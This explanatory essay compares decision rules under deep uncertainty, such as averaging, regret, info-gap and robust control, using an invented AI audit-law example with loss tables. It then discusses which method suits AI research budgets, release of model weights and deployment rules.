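A legislature writing a new AI audit law could set a start date, as Illinois did for its first outside audits of AI developers. It could instead set a threshold that triggers audits, as Anthropic did for its extra precautions, or do nothing until something goes wrong. This invented example compares the three options, using numbers chosen so that the methods give different answers.

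### Three options and three structures

The legislature has three options:

- Wait: require nothing until a serious incident prompts a new law.
- Trigger: require audits of powerful models once the measured pace of AI progress doubles.
- Act now: require audits from next year, whatever the pace.

Its advisers disagree about how AI will progress. Under steady growth, the pace never doubles. Under accelerating growth, it doubles and the usual measurements show it. Under hidden acceleration, it doubles but the measurements don't show it, perhaps because models already solve nearly every task in the tests, or because companies keep their best models private. The last two accounts differ in structure because only accelerating growth links the real pace to the number regulators watch.

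| Loss | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Hidden acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Trigger | 3 | 12 | 80 |
| Act now | 15 | 18 | 30 |

The losses put the cost of audits and the harm from unaudited models on one scale. Trigger loses 3 even under steady growth because measuring costs money. Under hidden acceleration, its alarm goes off far too late, so it does little better than Wait.

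Suppose the advisers settle on weights of 70%, 20% and 10%. The expected losses are

Wait: 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 22

Trigger: 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 12 + 0.1 × 80 = 12.5

Act now: 0.7 × 15 + 0.2 × 18 + 0.1 × 30 = 17.1

Model averaging therefore picks Trigger. Regret, the gap between an option's loss and the smallest loss under the same structure, favors a different option.

| Regret | Steady growth | Accelerating growth | Hidden acceleration | Largest |
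|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 48 | 70 | 70 |
| Trigger | 3 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Act now | 15 | 6 | 0 | 15 |

A legislature that wanted to minimize its largest possible regret would act now. Both calculations are correct. Averaging multiplies Trigger's regret of 50 by the 10% weight on hidden acceleration, while the regret rule counts it in full.

### Rules that use no probabilities

Decision theorists have several standard rules for choosing without probabilities. In the formulas below, L and R are the loss and regret of option s under structure f, n is the number of structures, and r is the largest regret the legislature will accept.

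| Rule | Choose the option with | Wait | Trigger | Act now | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | the smallest value of max L(s, f) | 100 | 80 | 30 | Act now |
| Savage (minimax regret) | the smallest value of max R(s, f) | 70 | 50 | 15 | Act now |
| Laplace | the smallest value of (1/n) Σ L(s, f) | 53.3 | 31.7 | 21 | Act now |
| Domain, r = 5 | the most structures where R(s, f) ≤ r | 1 | 2 | 1 | Trigger |
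| Domain, r = 15 | the same | 1 | 2 | 3 | Act now |

"Act now" appears repeatedly in the last column, but this is weak evidence for acting now. Wald's rule depends only on hidden acceleration here, because every option does worst in that case, and Laplace's rule gives it a weight of one third. Advisers who believe its probability is 10% would reject both rules.

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) traces such disagreements to three choices inside each rule: whether it uses raw losses, regrets or a pass mark; which futures it includes; and how it combines them. It suggests a pass mark where there is a hard requirement, such as a city not running out of water, and regret where people worry about building too much. The worse a failure would be, the more weight a rule should give to bad futures. People often worry that audit laws will overregulate, which is a reason to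 consider regret. But if one option does better than another under every structure, all of these rules rank the pair the same way, so there is no need to choose a rule.

*How robust is a robust policy?* compares five such measures on European energy policy. It recommends using several measures and reporting average performance separately from its spread. Here the legislature would see that acting now raises the average loss by 4.6 compared with Trigger but cuts the worst loss from 80 to 30. Those two figures are probably more useful to the legislature than any single score.

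The domain criterion comes closest to RDM's aim of doing acceptably over a wide range of futures, but its result depends on how much regret is allowed. With a limit of 5, Trigger passes under steady and accelerating growth, while Act now passes only under hidden acceleration. The two tie at limits from 6 up to just below 15. With a limit of 15, Act now passes in every future.

Like the Inland Empire's cost limit, a pass mark doesn't reflect the size of a failure, so with a limit of 5, a regret of 6 counts the same as one of 50. The documentation for rapid.robustness, a software package that calculates these rules, recommends the criterion for cases where an option's distance from the line doesn't matter. That distance clearly matters for an audit law, so analysts would at least need to report results for several limits.

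Whether an option passes a regret limit also depends on which other options are listed, because regret is measured against the best of them. Suppose someone proposes halting all AI training, with losses of 60, 40 and 10. The halt has the lowest loss of any option under hidden acceleration, so Act now's regret there rises from 0 to 20. With a limit of 15, Act now falls from three passes to two and ties with Trigger, although its own losses have not changed and the halt itself passes only once.

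In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) therefore prefer a fixed limit on the outcome itself. With a maximum loss of 30, Act now passes under all three structures and Trigger under two, whether or not the halt is among the options. They add that an outcome can be a catastrophe even if it is not much worse than the best available one. A runaway greenhouse effect that made the planet uninhabitable would still be a catastrophe if people noticed it too late to prevent it.

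Starr's domain criterion, proposed in the 1960s, counts possible sets of weights instead of futures. It chooses the option that has the lowest expected loss under the largest share of them. If all possible weights for the three structures count equally, Act now wins under about 72% of them, Trigger under 27% and Wait under less than 1%. But if the legislature lists three almost identical versions of Act now, with audits every five, six or seven months, and they split that share evenly, each gets about 24% and Trigger wins. Mogensen and Thorstad compare this to vote-splitting in elections. Their remedy, which resembles approval voting, counts each set of weights in favor of every option that is good enough under it.

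### The weight at which the choice changes

Instead of choosing a rule, the legislature can ask how much weight on hidden acceleration would change its decision. Let q be that weight, and let steady and accelerating growth share the rest in the ratio 7 to 2, as before. Then

EL(Trigger) = 5(1 − q) + 80q

EL(Act now) = 15.7(1 − q) + 30q

Trigger and Act now have equal expected losses when q is about 17.6%. Trigger has the lower expected loss below that point, and Act now does above it. Wait never has the lowest expected loss at this ratio. Advisers who put q at 5% and 15% can therefore both support Trigger, while advisers who put it at 25% and 60% can both support Act now.

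The threshold depends on the losses. If Trigger lost 60 under hidden acceleration instead of 80, the legislature would need a weight of about 26% to act now. People who agree about q but disagree about the losses can therefore disagree about the threshold.

Mogensen and Thorstad's main example is a 2000 study of climate policy in which Robalino and Lempert made a similar map. They compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for new technology across 1,611 futures. They showed which policy did better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of markets that depart from the standard economic model. The combined policy was preferable when both probabilities were moderate or large. Readers could find their own beliefs on the map without first agreeing on the two probabilities.

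### How scenario discovery suggests a fourth option

All the rules so far choose from a fixed list, and the best option may not be on it. Three structures give a search algorithm little to find, so analysts would first turn the example into a simulation that varies how fast AI improves, when it accelerates, how much of the acceleration the measurements detect and how long auditors take to start work. They would run Trigger through thousands of simulated futures and mark it as a failure in each one where its loss exceeded 30.

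Suppose the search finds that Trigger usually fails when the pace more than doubles and the measurements detect less than half of the increase. The legislature can do little about the pace in the short run, but it can improve the measurements by funding evaluators to write their own tests, examine unreleased models and check how much of a company's research is done by AI. In RDM, the quality of measurement would then count as a lever rather than an uncertainty.

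The new option, Trigger with independent measurement, has assumed losses of 5, 13 and 35. Its losses are slightly higher than plain Trigger's in the two easier cases and less than half of plain Trigger's in the hard case.

| Option | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 22 | 70 |
| Trigger | 12.5 | 50 |
| Act now | 17.1 | 15 |
| Trigger with independent measurement | 9.6 | 5 |

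The new option is best under both averaging and minimax regret, so the legislature no longer has to choose between the two methods. It has the lowest expected loss for any weight on hidden acceleration between about 4% and 64%, if the other two structures keep their 7 to 2 ratio. Advisers on opposite sides of the 18% threshold can therefore agree on it if their weights are within that range. A legislature that follows Wald's rule, or that refuses any loss above 30, would still act now, because the new option could lead to a loss of 35.

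A careful analyst could have reached the same idea from the average, because hidden acceleration contributes 8 of the 12.5 points in Trigger's expected loss. Scenario discovery is more useful when there are many uncertain inputs and a small table can't show which ones cause the failures.

The result depends heavily on the loss of 35 under hidden acceleration, which assumes that independent measurement mostly works. If that loss were above 45, Act now would have the smaller maximum regret. If it were above 64, even plain Trigger would have the lower expected loss. Eleven weeks with internal data at Anthropic still left METR with a wide range of possible speed-ups, which is a reason for caution. Before adopting this option, a legislature would want a trial in which evaluators try to detect an acceleration whose size someone else already knows.

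### Whether a list of futures is already a set of weights

A Bayesian, who represents uncertainty with probabilities, can object that none of this avoids weighting the models. A legislature that acts now behaves as if hidden acceleration had a probability above 18%, even if it claims to avoid using probabilities. The complete class theorems generalize this point. Under fairly broad conditions, if no alternative does at least as well as a rule in every future and better in some, a Bayesian with some set of probabilities would make the same choices as the rule. On this view, it is more honest to state the probabilities and let people criticize them.

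The way futures are listed can also weight them implicitly. Under Laplace's rule, splitting steady growth into four slightly different versions changes the choice from Act now to Trigger. Such copies don't affect Wald's and Savage's rules, but leaving out a future can. Without hidden acceleration, the largest regrets of Wait, Trigger and Act now are 48, 3 and 15, so Savage's rule picks Trigger. The decision under that rule therefore depends on who judges whether hidden acceleration is plausible enough to include.

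Mogensen and Thorstad object to the domain criterion because an analyst who says that a plan succeeds in "more" futures needs some way to measure how large a set of futures is, and that measure looks very much like a probability. Comparing sets of weights instead of futures may not help. An analyst who treats every set of weights for the three structures as equally likely can average them, and the average gives each structure a weight of one third, as Laplace's rule does.

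They offer a partial reply. If the evidence supports only a range of probabilities, no set of weights within the range is the true one, so measuring the range does not assign probabilities to candidates for the truth. This reply works only for sets of weights. They find the objection harder to answer when analysts count futures, as RDM studies usually do, because exactly one future will happen.

Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested hundreds of holders of water rights in the Colorado River's upper basin under four sets of futures. One set sampled conditions evenly around recent history, one followed climate projections, one followed reconstructions of the distant past, and the last sampled evenly across the whole range of the other three. The ranking of users by robustness changed with the set,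 as did the factors that seemed most important to monitor. Sampling evenly also treats the uncertain factors as independent, although in a real river basin they may change together. The science magazine Eos reports the researchers' advice to test several competing hypotheses about the future, since nobody can tell which is the most plausible.

The choice of futures mattered less in *Impact of scenario selection on robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2020), which used the Lake Problem, a standard exercise about how much pollution a town can release into a lake. Changing the futures greatly changed each option's robustness score but had a relatively small effect on the ranking of the options. This is one simplified case, so it does not overturn the Colorado result. Together, the two results suggest checking the ranking under several sets of futures and giving little weight to the scores.

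The best reply to the Bayesian is that RDM postpones the weighting and makes it less precise. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) describes the usual practice, in which analysts treat futures as equally likely at first and judge their likelihood later with the people involved. As on the Colorado River, the legislature then needs to judge only whether one probability is above or below a threshold, here 18%. Legislators can agree to act now without agreeing on a number, as long as each puts the probability at 18% or more. A Bayesian who tried many different weights would reach the same threshold, and the two approaches would then differ little. The objection still holds against anyone who presents a count of successful futures as if it involved no judgment about their likelihood.

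### Info-gap theory

Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts with a best estimate and an outcome that is good enough, and measures how wrong the estimate can be before an option might fail to deliver that outcome. *What Makes A Good Decision?*, which Ben-Haim co-wrote, defends this as a standard of rational choice when nobody can give meaningful probabilities, and argues that trying to maximize expected value then may be self-deceptive.

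For the audit law, the robustness of option s is

α̂(s) = the largest α for which EL(s, p) ≤ Lc for all weights p within α of the estimate,

where Lc is the largest acceptable expected loss. The estimate is again 70%, 20% and 10%. In the worst case, α moves from steady growth to hidden acceleration, which adds 77α to Trigger's expected loss but only 15α to Act now's. The table gives the error in percentage points that each option can tolerate.

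| Acceptable expected loss | Wait | Trigger | Act now | Trigger with independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fails already | 3 | Fails already | 18 |
| 20 | Fails already | 10 | 19 | 35 |

Among the original three options, the legislature would choose Trigger if the largest loss it would accept is below about 18.2, and would act now if it would accept more. Info-gap therefore shows how much expected performance the legislature gives up for more room for error, but it does not give a single answer either.

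Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, apply the theory to defense budgets. They consider a government that divides its spending between high-technology forces and large traditional ones. They assume that high-technology forces reduce the average damage from an attack but leave a greater risk of extreme damage, defined as a loss of more than 60% of national output. The government has only a poor idea of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. They find that a government that wants some protection against errors in its model should change both the size of its budget and the split between the two types of force.

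They describe maximizing expected utility as "completely non-robust" to errors in the model, which is true in a narrow sense. If the legislature required an expected loss no higher than 12.5, the lowest among the original options, Trigger would meet the requirement only if the weights were exactly right or wrong in a favorable direction. But Act now is equally fragile if it is held to its own estimate of 17.1. The fragility comes from requiring a result at least as good as the model's estimate, so it does not show that Trigger is a bad choice.

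Critics object that info-gap searches outward from an estimate that may be badly wrong. McPhail and colleagues left it out of their 2018 comparison for this reason, calling its measure of robustness local and unsuited to deep uncertainty. They also object that it expands the uncertainty in every factor at the same rate. In the example, the advisers might be fairly sure about steady growth and know almost nothing about hidden acceleration, but α applies equally to both weights. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician who has long criticized the theory, argues that its robustness calculation is just Wald's worst-case rule applied near the estimate. Defenders answer that a worst case over every possibility can be unboundedly bad, and that people still need to know how far off their best estimate can be.

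That defense is reasonable when the estimate is roughly right. It is less convincing for AI timelines, where the favored growth curve has changed several times since 2020. If the true weight on hidden acceleration were 60%, an analysis that tested only weights within 10 points of 10% would give no warning.

### Economists on models that may be wrong

Economists have worked on a closely related problem, how a central bank or an investor should act on a model that is probably wrong in some unknown way. In the best-known approach, Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent imagine an adversary who can distort the model's probabilities but pays a penalty for moving far from them. The decision-maker chooses the option that does best against this adversary. With losses, each option's score is

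V(s) = max over q of [Σ q(f) × L(s, f) − θ × D(q, p)].

Here p is the original set of weights and q is the distorted one. D is the relative entropy, Σ q(f) × ln[q(f)/p(f)], which measures how far apart they are. The parameter θ measures trust in the model. A very large θ penalizes distortion so heavily that V is the expected loss under p, while a very small θ moves V toward Wald's worst case.

| Trust in the weights | V(Trigger) | V(Act now) | Choice |
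|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 17.1 | Trigger |
| θ = 100 | 15.6 | 17.2 | Trigger |
| θ = 50 | 20.0 | 17.3 | Act now |

At θ = 50, the adversary raises the weight on hidden acceleration from 10% to about 33% when it tests Trigger. The method finds the error that would hurt each option most, whereas info-gap applies the same limit to every weight. With this method, an analyst can keep one model and still guard against moderate mistakes in it.

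The legislature would still have to choose θ, which has no obvious meaning to a politician. Economists often set it by asking which distortions the available data could not rule out, but AI policy has little data for that. The approach is also local, in that the adversary can never raise the weight of a structure that the original model gives zero weight, because the penalty for adding it is infinite. None of these methods can protect against hidden acceleration unless it is already on the list of structures.

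### Which method suits which AI decision

Which method suits a decision depends mostly on whether people can reverse the decision, whether data exist for weighting the models, whether there is a usable signpost, and whether the parties agree on their goals. The table applies these four criteria to three real kinds of decision about AI.

| Decision | Reversible? | Data for weighting models? | Usable signpost? | Agreement on goals? | Most suitable method |
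|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research budgets | Mostly, each year | Some, on the pace of progress | Helpful but not essential | Fairly broad | Model averaging |
| Release of model weights | No | Little, for rare and severe harms | Only before release | Limited | A fixed limit on harm, tested under each structure |
| Deployment rules | Mostly | More as incidents accumulate | Yes, if companies report incidents | Partial | RDM with an adaptive strategy |

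Averaging suits research budgets because money is easy to divide and mistakes in the weights do little harm. Suppose a funder splits its money between two research programs, each useful under only one account of how AI develops, and the value of each program grows with the square root of its funding. If the accounts have probabilities of 60% and 40%, the best split is 69% to 31%. A funder who wrongly thought they were equally likely would split the money evenly and lose 2% of the achievable value. If the true probabilities were 80% and 20%, the even split would lose 14%. The funder can therefore act before resolving most of the uncertainty. The exception is work that takes many years, such as training specialists, because next year's budget cannot make up for a late start.

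Releasing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, is close to the opposite case. Once people have copied the file, the developer cannot recall it. Suppose another year of testing delays benefits, for a loss of 10, and releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 200. Releasing now is better only if the chance of danger is below 5%. If the developer could withdraw the model and limit the loss to 20, the break-even chance would be 50%. A developer who averaged over growth models without accounting for the fact that a release can't be undone would release too readily.

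For this decision, a fixed limit on harm, checked under each model structure that experts take seriously, is a better test than counting the futures in which a release avoids failure, because a single failure can be permanent. The harm has to be compared with what would happen anyway, since withholding weights prevents little harm if equally capable ones are already public. Delay is worthwhile only if the extra year of testing is likely to reveal something.

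RDM is better suited to rules for deployed models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it, add monitoring or withdraw it within days. Fraud attempts and security incidents happen often enough for analysts to score rival risk models against them, so stacking could set some of those risk models' weights. Regulators could then start with moderate requirements and tie stricter ones to signposts such as the rate of serious incidents. This approach would not work for a harm that is irreversible the first time it happens, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's control. For such harms, deployment is more like releasing a model's weights, and safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

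Practical help for such a study is limited. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026) collected 28 guides and games and 16 software tools in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*. The guides tend to focus on water planning and contain little instruction on how to carry out particular methods. Most of the software is not specific to any field, so an AI regulator could use it, but would have to supply its own model of companies and incidents.

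Disagreement about goals affects deployment rules, as it affected the sharing of the Colorado River. Suppose a stricter rule delays a useful medical system by six months and prevents some fraud. No growth model can show how much fraud the rule must prevent to justify the delay. A single loss table like the one for the audit law would build one answer into its numbers and hide the disagreement.
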